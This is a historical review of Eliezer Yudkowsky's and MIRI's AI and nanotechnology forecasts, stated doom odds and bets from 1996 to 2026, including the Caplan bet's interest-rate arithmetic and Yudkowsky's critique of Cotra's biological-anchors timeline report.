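# Forecasts, bets and odds of survival stated by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the leaders of MIRI, 1996 to 2026

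## Dates for the Singularity, 1996 to 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American writer and researcher best known for arguing that artificial intelligence smarter than humans is likely to kill everyone. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. The nonprofit first planned to build a superhuman AI, and later turned to research on making such an AI safe. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Tyler Emerson as executive director from 2004 to 2009, Michael Vassar as president from 2009 to 2012, and Luke Muehlhauser (2011 to 2015) and Nate Soares (from 2015) as executive directors. In 2023 Soares became president and Malo Bourgon became chief executive.

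Yudkowsky began forecasting the Singularity before the institute was founded. He posted many of these early forecasts to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would remake the human condition. In a July 2001 post, *Re: What is the singularity?*, he defined the Singularity as "the rise of greater-than-human intelligence", together with the resulting breakdown of prediction. The idea came from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who said in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Almost every date Yudkowsky gave over the next eight years falls within that range. He expected to bring about the Singularity with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human, redesigns itself, and uses each improvement to make the next one.

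Five kinds of claim sit side by side in these early writings, and they are easy to confuse:

- A predicted date is when Yudkowsky thought something would happen.
- A target date is when he wanted a project to finish, whether or not he expected it to.
- The chance of doom if superintelligence is built leaves out every other way for humanity to die.
- The chance of doom overall counts those other ways, and also allows for nobody ever building a superintelligence.
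- The odds of success concern the work of Yudkowsky and his colleagues, and how likely it is to produce a safe superintelligence.

Readers have confused Yudkowsky's target dates and the ends of his ranges with his best guesses. When the writer Kevin Kelly listed people's Singularity dates, Yudkowsky's entry was 2005, which was the bottom of a range he had given and, separately, the year he was aiming for, but never his best guess.

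### First guesses

The earliest statement in this record gives no date for the Singularity. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced two new web pages to "all humans on the planet Earth" in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. His description of the first, an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

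Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, and in a version from around 2001 he recalled that a few years earlier he would have told people the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2020. His "real guess" had been around 2008 to 2015, and he had widened that range at both ends until a Singularity outside it no longer seemed very likely. The wider range was a rough confidence interval, though he attached no percentage to it.

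Yudkowsky (1999) gave a broader guess in *Major Technologies*, a January 1999 reply to another list member who had asked for plausible futures without requiring dates or predictions. He expected "a major storm within the next 15 years", with religious riots over brain modification and perhaps the secession of the technical community from the United States. It should "all be over by: 2025, 2005 min, 2040 max", a range that covered both good and bad outcomes. He considered a seed AI humanity's best hope, and thought the most likely causes of death were runaway nanotechnology and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology.

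Two months later, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 30% at the very most. *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999), a reply of 25 March from a frequent opponent on the list, quotes the passage. Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to pass human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He thought his own planned AI, Elisson, might be ready by 2006 on the most optimistic view, and that the war could come as early as 2003.

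A much later forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, misstates these figures as a forecast of a 70% or greater chance of extinction from nanotechnology, with a catastrophe some time between 2003 and 2015. Yudkowsky gave 30% as the upper limit on the chance of surviving all threats, including hostile AI. He gave 2003 as the earliest date for a war and 2015 as the date by which he expected one.

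In the same thread that day, Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody did build a superintelligence, how it would treat humans was "a fifty-fifty coinflip", and that this coinflip was worth ten times more than all the other happy outcomes put together. By spring 1999 he had therefore given two different chances of doom, about 50% if superintelligence arrived and at least 70% overall. If nearly all of humanity's chance of survival depended on superintelligence, as he believed, these figures imply a chance of at most about 60% that it would arrive before something else killed everyone.

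### The race with nanotechnology

The hurry makes sense only in light of nanotechnology. On the list, the word meant machines that build objects atom by atom, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, including "assemblers" that could copy themselves. "Grey goo" meant assemblers that never stop copying themselves and consume the planet.

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was close. In an essay he last revised in 1999, quoted at length in Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he pointed out that laboratories could already produce any DNA sequence, and from it any protein, and that atomic probes could place single atoms and form chemical bonds. He argued that, with a time machine, 100K of data from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that would give us nanotechnology overnight. Only the knowledge was missing, and it might come at any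 time. He believed that Drexler was then predicting nanotechnology by 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010".

His view of the danger shifted during the year. In January he expected naive researchers to publish their results and someone to reduce the Earth to goo. By August the argument on the list was about deliberate weapons. The post *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* cites "Yudkowsky's Fourth Threat", the rule that people always use technologies with military potential. He later added a comparison with the Cold War. He thought that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lack those limits.

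Yudkowsky compared technologies by "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) time, the year each would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the others came first. In July 1999, his *Re: IA vs. AI* gave 2015 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI beyond the human level, and 2040 for uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. He thought that if they arrived in that order, nanotechnological weapons would kill everyone before the other two were developed. He considered uploading too far behind to catch up, but AI was only five years behind, and he thought money and effort could speed it up.

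Den Otter thought this was mad. He wanted to delay the Singularity by almost any means until he could become superintelligent himself, and proposed leaving for Mars in the meantime. He also raised a serious objection, that Yudkowsky was overrating "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and underrating minds beyond anything humans could imagine. Yudkowsky replied within hours that delay greatly raised the probability of a killing war. He argued that whatever the relative odds of a hostile or a benevolent AI, a person had a better chance of getting what they wanted "if you create an AI Power as fast as possible" ("Power" was the list's word for a superintelligence), because goo would certainly eat them and a superintelligence might not.

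Yudkowsky put the chance that a superintelligence would turn out badly at one half, but still concluded that the danger lay in building it too late, the reverse of his later position. That conclusion depends almost entirely on his forecast of a nanotechnology war by 2015. Without the war, a one-half chance of disaster for humanity would be a reason to wait.

### Target dates

If AI was due in 2020 and the weapons in 2010 or 2015, somebody had to make AI arrive sooner. When a correspondent asked in September 1999 where the 2020 figure came from, Yudkowsky explained in *Re: Singularity?* that it was based on the time AI researchers would need "if I'm not running things". He said he would like to have it done by 2005, so he thought his own involvement might save fifteen years. He had described the general attitude that June in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project*, where he wrote that a futurist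 sees possibilities and a Singularitarian, meaning someone who works to bring the Singularity about, sees goals.

Yudkowsky's most detailed dated scenario, and the least like a forecast, is the "hoped-for timeline" he posted on 18 October 1999 in *The next 100 months*. Nothing much happens until July 2007. By then a Singularity Institute (none existed when he wrote) has established a monthly custom in which the whole planet donates its spare computing power to a charity, and the institute books the following January's turn. In its press release, the institute mentions testing an AI but deliberately avoids the word "Singularity". The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At 9 a.m. Eastern time it breaks through a bottleneck and begins rewriting itself wholesale. By 10 it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and ordered an assembler, and by 11 copies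 of the assembler have spread through the atmosphere. The Singularity arrives worldwide at 2 p.m., without fuss, mess or "time to panic".

Yudkowsky gave a more serious date ten weeks later, on New Year's Day 2000. In his announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set the same target, "with 2005 being preferable". He warned that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for getting AI into use before more destructive technologies. He planned to release an open-source AI as a programming tool, let an industry grow around it, and use the resulting improvements to build a seed AI. He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 on hand to be sure of lasting three years.

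The most careful forecast of the period is in an appendix to the plan and concerns nanotechnology. Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015. His midpoint was 2012, which he then moved up to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and announced investment. His date for AI stayed at 2020, so the gap between the two doubled from five years to ten. Elsewhere in the plan he was gloomier, writing that the deadline was starting to look more like 2005, which was "not impossible, but it's damned tenuous". In case nanotechnology came first, he proposed survival stations in space and a seed AI designed in advance, crude enough to run on brute force once nanotechnology had supplied the hardware.

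Odds of success are scarce in these years. The closest example is from March 2000, in an exchange about whether a superintelligence would keep the goals its makers specified. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky called 70% "a reasonable upper bound on our chance of success". He offered this bound as one that even his opponent could accept, and added that one could just as well set an upper bound on the chance of failure.

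The plan became obsolete almost at once, when the institute was founded that July. Yudkowsky now thought that a small private team could design a seed AI with fewer resources, and dropped the idea of growing an industry first. By October 2000 the institute was predicting on its website that its own AI would pass the human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel and others date this prediction to 2001. The institute called it "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". In the revised "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky said he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur, but his target was 2005, and he thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. He added that the institute would like to finish in 2008 or so.

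Still, the website's guess was more than a target, because it included the word "probably". The January deadline had become the expected date by October because of a new opinion about how hard seed AI would be.

### "Before 2030"

Yudkowsky, aged twenty-one, made the most confident statement of the period on 10 July 2001. List members were worried about dying before technology could save them, and he had told everyone under forty that they had a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age. When someone objected that this sounded like faith, Yudkowsky (2001) stood by the claim in *Re: life extension advocacy plans*. He expected everything to be settled within the decade, with a delay until 2020 if something unexpected got in the way. He gave no real probability to a Singularity as late as 2030. He wrote that it would be "all over, one way or the other, before 2030", though the coming technologies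 might kill everyone or save everyone.

When asked for arguments based on numbers and facts, Yudkowsky declined to give them. He replied that if there was enough leeway to prove anything by choosing the right arguments, mathematical projection was the wrong tool for the question. He relied on his feel for the technologies, and said he heard "a world that is already trembling".

### What became of the dates

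Nearly all of these dates have now passed. No seed AI ran in 2005, 2008 or 2010, and the institute's window closed in 2020 without the predicted event. The institute had commissioned a new programming language, Flare, for building its AI, and cancelled it in 2003. There was no nanotechnological war by 2015. Drexler's assemblers do not exist, which puts the outcome outside the 95% range in the plan. That miss counts for more than the others because the prediction had a stated probability and the targets all depended on it. Yudkowsky had built his curve from expert guesses, including Drexler's, so the error was not his alone. *Major Technologies* gave a date of 2025, which has also passed, and an outer limit of 2040, which is still ahead.

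The only date still to come is 2030, which is also when a later bet of Yudkowsky's ends. The July 2001 forecast could still come true, and the state of AI in late 2026 is reason to take it seriously. But Yudkowsky expected the matter to be settled by about 2011, or by 2020 at the latest, and he was counting on nanotechnology as well as AI. A Singularity in 2029 would therefore fit the forecast's date but support little of his reasoning.

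On his personal website, Yudkowsky now asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", whose opinions he does not share. He also asks them to forget the word "Singularity", which he says had a much narrower meaning when the institute began. He was nineteen or twenty when he wrote most of these forecasts, and people disagree about how much his age excuses them. Garfinkel still counts them as evidence about his judgment.

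In 2021 Yudkowsky defended the form of his "2020; nanowar, before 2015" forecast, writing that almost nobody in 1999 was putting probability distributions on things. That is a fair defence of the March 1999 post, but less fair for *The Plan to Singularity*, finished by the end of that year. There Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a distribution and wrote that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties".

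## Withheld dates, stated odds and the bet with Bryan Caplan, 2002 to 2020

Yudkowsky named years in his forecasts less often after he changed his mind about AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates the change to late 2002. He worked out what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done, and concluded that they would have killed everyone.

He had allowed for this in 1999, when he put the odds at fifty-fifty, but he writes that the danger had never been real to him. He had believed that if humanity survived nanotechnology, the Singularity would come and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Later he accepted that the makers of an AI would have to design it to be friendly. Even then he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure", any more than a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt believes in car crashes. He finally understood that "Nature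 was allowed to kill me", and that even the best project in the world, with a good argument for every step, could get everybody killed.

He therefore no longer accepted his old argument for speed. He now thought that being the best available option did not make a plan safe, and that his younger self should have refused to go ahead until he knew that it was. A commenter on the essay argued that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than making one powerful, so a team that insisted on solving friendliness first was unlikely to be the first to build a powerful AI.

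Yudkowsky was slow to become modest about his own team. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a recruiting page from about 2005 in which Yudkowsky still planned to build the AI with a handful of brilliant people, using a theory deeper than anything he had published. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said he usually pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small programming team has a few new insights and its AI then rewrites itself. He had mostly stopped giving dates by then, though he still made forecasts about how AI would develop.

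### Odds without dates

In 2011 the mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky for his blog. Yudkowsky listed his plans in order: a book on rationality, at least a year of studying mathematics, the theory of how a self-modifying AI could keep its goals, and finally running the AI. He gave no year for finishing any of it. In the argument that followed with the science fiction writer Greg Egan, he wrote of the odds of "us being wiped out by badly done AI", "I think they're easily larger than 10%." He also said that if somebody could show by a qualitative argument that the chance was under 1%, his institute would drop AI until it had dealt with more realistic dangers.

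When Baez asked about timescales, Yudkowsky said he had no logical way of knowing and "was reluctant to just make one up". He found the timing of an intelligence explosion, a runaway series of self-improvements by an AI, much harder to guess than whether it would happen at all.

He gave the 10% as a minimum, set no deadline, and did not say whether it assumed that somebody builds a superintelligence. On LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, one critic asked whether he meant the next fifty years. Another reader, unsure of the year, recalled him saying that he split his planning effort about equally between a Singularity before 2040 and one after it.

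Yudkowsky had private views on when AI would arrive. In 2013 Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, wrote that his median date for roughly human-level AI was near the end of the century, and later gave Yudkowsky the figure 2083. Yudkowsky called this "enormously optimistic". He wrote that if he believed it, he would be hugely relieved and would put almost all his current time and money into teaching rationality instead. He had assumed that the institute's core researchers had long since converged on a range that excluded 2083. So his own median was much earlier, but he did not publish it.

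Yudkowsky's odds of doom in these years may have been higher than 10%. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky recalled, years later, a figure "around the 50% range" for the early 2010s. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with a minimum of 10%. Garfinkel thinks 50% was higher than the arguments of the time could support, because they relied on a very sudden jump in AI ability that many researchers have since come to doubt.

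### A "medium probability" of success

In 2013, a LessWrong reader asked what lay behind Yudkowsky's claim that MIRI had a "medium probability" of success. Yudkowsky rejected the argument that even a minuscule chance of saving the entire future would justify any donation because the stakes were so large, so he needed MIRI's chance to be better than minuscule.

He answered that almost nobody else was trying. He knew of no other group running such workshops or working out how a self-modifying AI could keep its goals, and he saw no reason paying people to work on a mathematical problem should fail just because the problem was important. He defined success as actually building a "Friendly AI", his name for a superintelligence that is safe and good for humanity. A sceptic in the thread replied that this was an argument for expecting progress rather than success, and that getting 80% of the way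 there is worth nothing "if we all die first".

Shulman's objection was harder to answer. He gave the cause of reducing AI risk a "small-to-medium probability" of making an astronomical difference. He thought MIRI's share of that probability had to be far smaller, because MIRI was tiny next to governments and the AI field, its approach might be irrelevant, and other people might have done the same work later.

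He also disputed the view that doom was almost certain without MIRI but that MIRI had good odds of preventing it. If ten to fifty people could solve AI safety in under fifty years, he argued, then a few hundred AIs not much cleverer than humans, but running 1,200 times faster, should solve it in less than a month, with humans restraining and testing them. A problem easy enough for MIRI to solve would therefore not be hopeless for everyone else. Wei Dai, another participant, replied that such AIs might be strong engineers but poor philosophers, and that the hard part was philosophical.

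A commenter called Furcas, not Yudkowsky, guessed that if the future went well, the chance that MIRI had been valuable was more than 10% and maybe 50%. Shulman thought MIRI had reduced the risk by less than ten percentage points, but that this was no reason to stop funding it. With world output at $80 trillion a year, a 10% chance of averting extinction would be worth trillions. Governments had also spent over $100 million on asteroids, which posed a yearly risk of about one in 100 million.

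Yudkowsky gave no number. "How do you estimate probabilities like that? I honestly haven't a clue," he wrote. He called the question wasted motion and a trap that forces a person to look arrogant. He thought donors could compare causes by relative plausibility, without absolute odds. He also objected to "reference class" reasoning, which judges a project by the success rate of similar ones, because it would leave people with no licence to attempt anything unusual.

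Shulman replied that the great start-up successes had looked reasonable in expected value beforehand, and that falling back on "heroic epistemology" was a bad sign. In an email that Yudkowsky asked to have posted, another participant remembered him saying that it would be hard to do top research while estimating a 1% chance of success. This is the most damaging point in the exchange, because it gives a motive for avoiding the estimate whether or not one is possible.

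Nate Soares put a lower limit on "medium" in 2016, answering a question on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought Yudkowsky had been contrasting the word with lottery-sized chances, so 1% or 10% would qualify. He did not think MIRI's odds of getting the first AGI designs to be easy to align were "stellar", but he was comfortable putting them above 1%. For humanity as a whole he guessed "a fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars". On this reading, a donor who took "medium" to mean about one in three was badly misled, though nobody at MIRI had given that figure.

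### Why MIRI gave no dates

Research supported MIRI's reluctance to name years. In *When will AI be created?*, Muehlhauser (2013) reviewed expert surveys and extrapolations from hardware and software, and explained why prediction is so hard. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had collected 95 published timeline predictions and found that the experts contradicted each other. They also argued that there were strong theoretical reasons to expect such predictions to be poor.

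Yudkowsky explained why he didn't give dates to the science journalist John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said the only threshold he cared about was the point where AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and that nobody can know whether it is near or far, since nobody has a graph of progress towards it or knows where it lies. He added that "Ignorance implies a wide credibility interval", not certainty that something is far off. In a later post, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he said he had spent two decades yelling at people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties. He and Soares still decline to name a year in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of their 2025 book.

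### "There's No Fire Alarm"

Yudkowsky makes the full argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. He argues against the idea that people can wait to work on AI safety until some event shows that AGI is close.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Each person tries to look calm and takes everyone else's calm as evidence that there is no danger. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes it common knowledge that people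 can leave without looking foolish. He thought there would be plenty of signs that AGI was coming, but no signal that would make it common knowledge that people could act on them without looking foolish.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that a distant arrival does not excuse waiting. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell had observed, people who knew that aliens would land in thirty years would start preparing now. Another was that inventors misjudge their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky granted that people had also said "fifty years" and been right, but he argued that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the invention is near or far off.

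Most forecasters are worse placed than Wright or Fermi, because they judge from average knowledge, while a breakthrough comes when the best-informed project is ready. People also judge the difficulty by today's tools. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, when splitting atoms was slow work by hand. Yudkowsky estimated that in machine learning, one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

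His last reason was that most forecasts made with confidence are not based on any model. At a conference where a panel of eminent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI systems scored 50 to 60% on these at the time, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years. Within months a paper reported up to 70%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was still below 80%, but it was much closer than expected.

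He made the same point with a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a 50% chance within 44 years. A random subset who were asked when every occupation could be automated gave 121 years for the same chance. Commenters partly explained the gap by noting that the second group had first dated four particular occupations and then the one they thought would be automated last, so they needed a later final answer to be consistent. The gap still suggests that none of the researchers had thought very hard about the question.

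Yudkowsky used AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of smoke, meaning a warning sign that people could dispute. He thought its methods were fairly general, unlike those of the chess computer Deep Blue, and that AI techniques would therefore go further than he had expected. But anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easy, and no fact would settle the disagreement. *Will AGI surprise the world?* had earlier quoted a similar forecast from him, that the public would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and Deep Blue. He also did not expect a later shock to improve the response, because of what he called the law of continued failure: a civilisation that would respond well to a clear warning would not have ignored the earlier ones.

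This is a strong argument for starting work early but weaker evidence about dates, because every historical example came sooner than expected. Yudkowsky had himself made a forecast that erred the other way, when he predicted in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. One commenter's comparison also somewhat weakens the Wright and Fermi examples. Somebody rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If a breakthrough depends on luck in this way, "fifty years" may be a sensible estimate even two years beforehand.

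The essay does contain forecasts. Yudkowsky said that timing is rarely predictable more than a year or two ahead, and gave "a significant chunk of probability" to there being little visible sign of AGI outside a secret project until it arrived. He imagined sceptics objecting, shortly before then, that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and people still disagree about how near AGI is, much as he expected. His central prediction is hard to get wrong, though, because it rules out only a sign clear enough for everyone to agree on.

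### Shorter timelines in 2017

Six months before the essay, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced that senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely. They cited growing money and talent in AI, the open pursuit of AGI by DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's laboratory, and AlphaGo's success without any big new idea. The researchers had no consensus, but their combined estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on there being no AGI by 2035. It also gave a "moderately higher" chance of AGI before then than they had given a year or two earlier. MIRI used 2035 only as an example and gave no percentage.

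The new view led MIRI to pay more attention to existing AI laboratories and to AI resembling present-day machine learning. It also led MIRI to keep some new research private, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer.

The update also includes graded forecasts, which are rare in this record. MIRI had predicted its progress in five research areas for 2015 and 2016 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it later published its own ratings of the results. Five of the ten predictions were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. All three that were too high concerned error tolerance and value specification, the categories to which MIRI assigned most of its work on machine learning. Soares predicted only "limited" progress in both categories for 2017.

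### The bet with Bryan Caplan

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If misaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world had ended. In 2001 Yudkowsky had also given 2030 as the year by which everything would be over.

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which define "ended" in Caplan's favour. If any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", Caplan wins, whatever else AI has done. Yudkowsky wins only if humans are gone and an AGI outside human control is spending most of the resources humanity could have used in space on things of little humane value. Caplan also wins if a particular person deliberately uses a controlled AGI to end the world in a particular way, but simply building an AGI and turning it loose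 counts as misaligned AI. The two also agreed to ignore the possibilities that everyone is living in a simulation or that an AGI is deceiving them.

Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one that AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan had won every public bet he had made, and Yudkowsky thought it would be funny to exploit both records by betting him that the world would end. He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but admitted that people might draw conclusions from his gut feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

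Yudkowsky lost the AlphaGo bet, the only one about AI progress he is known to have settled by then, because he had expected AI to do worse than it did.

People often describe the Caplan bet as 50-50 odds on doom by 2030. Since Yudkowsky has the money for thirteen years, that is wrong unless money earns nothing. Suppose he can earn, or would otherwise have to pay, a real interest rate *r*, meaning interest above inflation. His $100 grows to 100(1 + *r*)^13. If *p* is the chance of doom, he expects to repay 200(1 − *p*). Setting the two equal gives the chance at which he breaks even:

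*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2

| Real interest rate | $100 after 13 years | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | about zero |

The bet is an ordinary loan at 5.5%, and a borrower who expected no doom could take it. Caplan made the same point when he called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan. Two people who agreed on the odds could still both gain from the bet. If both put doom at 10%, for example, it pays a borrower whose rate is 5% and a lender whose rate is 2%.

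Caplan also had to allow for the chance that Yudkowsky would not pay. Assuming a 90% chance of payment if the world survives and a 2% interest rate, Caplan's break-even chance of doom falls from 35% to 28%. The sum was also trivial, and Yudkowsky wanted to lose. Reading the bet as 50-50 odds fits badly with MIRI's update three months later, in which his colleagues thought it quite likely that there would be no AGI by 2035. The bet suggests that Yudkowsky took doom before 2030 seriously, but it is poor evidence for any particular percentage.

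The bet is still open. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation. This bet has less than four years to run, so interest affects the break-even odds much less than in the first. At a 2% interest rate, Colburn needs a chance of doom of at least 46% to break even, so "50-50" is nearly right for him.

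An older bet suggests a much more extreme opinion. The commenter "entirelyuseless" wrote under Caplan's 2017 post that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a misaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of both happening is 1%. With 2% interest and a payment twenty years later, the break-even chance rises only to about 1.5%.

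The 2008 bet has no deadline, so it doesn't show when he expected superintelligence. It is about what happens once a misaligned one exists. If he was sure that somebody would eventually build one, taking the bet at face value meant giving humanity no more than about a 1% chance of surviving it. If he thought there was only a 50% chance that anyone would build one, the limit was about 2%. Either limit is compatible with overall odds of doom near 50% a few years later, provided he still thought there was a fair chance that nobody would build a misaligned one.

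## The 2021 argument against dating AGI from biology

In 2020, MIRI was declining to name years for the arrival of human-level AI. That year Open Philanthropy, a foundation with probably most of the money in AI safety research, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when it would arrive. Cotra announced the result in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that the numbers were "very much in flux" and were not the foundation's official view. In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the method at length.

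### Cotra's method

Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such an AI would probably have to be about as smart as a human. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train one, then looked for the year in which somebody could afford it.

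Cotra counted computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The brain has about 10^15 synapses. Each fires about once a second, and each firing does perhaps one FLOP, which makes 10^15 FLOP per second. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put the plausible range for the brain at 10^13 to 10^17. After comparing natural systems with artificial ones, Cotra assumed that an AI would be ten times less efficient than a brain and would need 10^16 FLOP per second.

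Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Cotra assumed a neural network with 10^15 parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had about 10^11. The computation needed for training also depends on the "horizon", which is how long the AI must act before it can find out how well it did. An AI that can learn to write books one sentence at a time has a shorter horizon than one that can learn only by finishing whole books. Cotra tried three horizons, each requiring a thousand times more computation than the last, and added three estimates based on other methods.

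| Anchor | Basis | FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback after hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Lifetime | A brain running for the 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence | 10^24 | 5% |
| Evolution | Every animal nervous system in history | 10^41 | 10% |
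| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six figures were much too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

She then projected the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and spending on training. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Her main evidence on algorithms was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every sixteen months. She thought progress would be slower on a task nobody could yet practise. She expected the largest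 training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, up to about 1% of national output.

The forecast date is when the rising budget meets the falling cost. Combining the anchors by weight gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### "The Trick That Never Works"

Yudkowsky wrote his reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), as an imaginary dialogue with a series of forecasters. It opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and, in Yudkowsky's telling, expected strong AI to arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008.

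Yudkowsky replied that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. As people learn more, the computing power required falls while the supply rises, so the supply must eventually meet the requirement. One can therefore predict that AGI will come, but not when.

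The next forecaster, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match a brain in 2023. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why computers would keep improving at the same rate for decades after that, when AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people could be designing the chips. The forecaster after Kurzweil, an unnamed person on the internet in about 2006, added up the computation of every brain in evolutionary history, got around 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI was far off. This person thought Moravec's only mistake was to count the computation that runs a brain and leave out the computation that produced it.

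Yudkowsky thought these forecasts all shared the same mistake. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argued that they use computation in equally different ways, and that people miss this only because they don't know how a brain computes or how the first AGI will. As he put it, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He concluded that the computation used by a brain, or by evolution, doesn't determine how much an AGI will need, and that averaging several such figures doesn't help.

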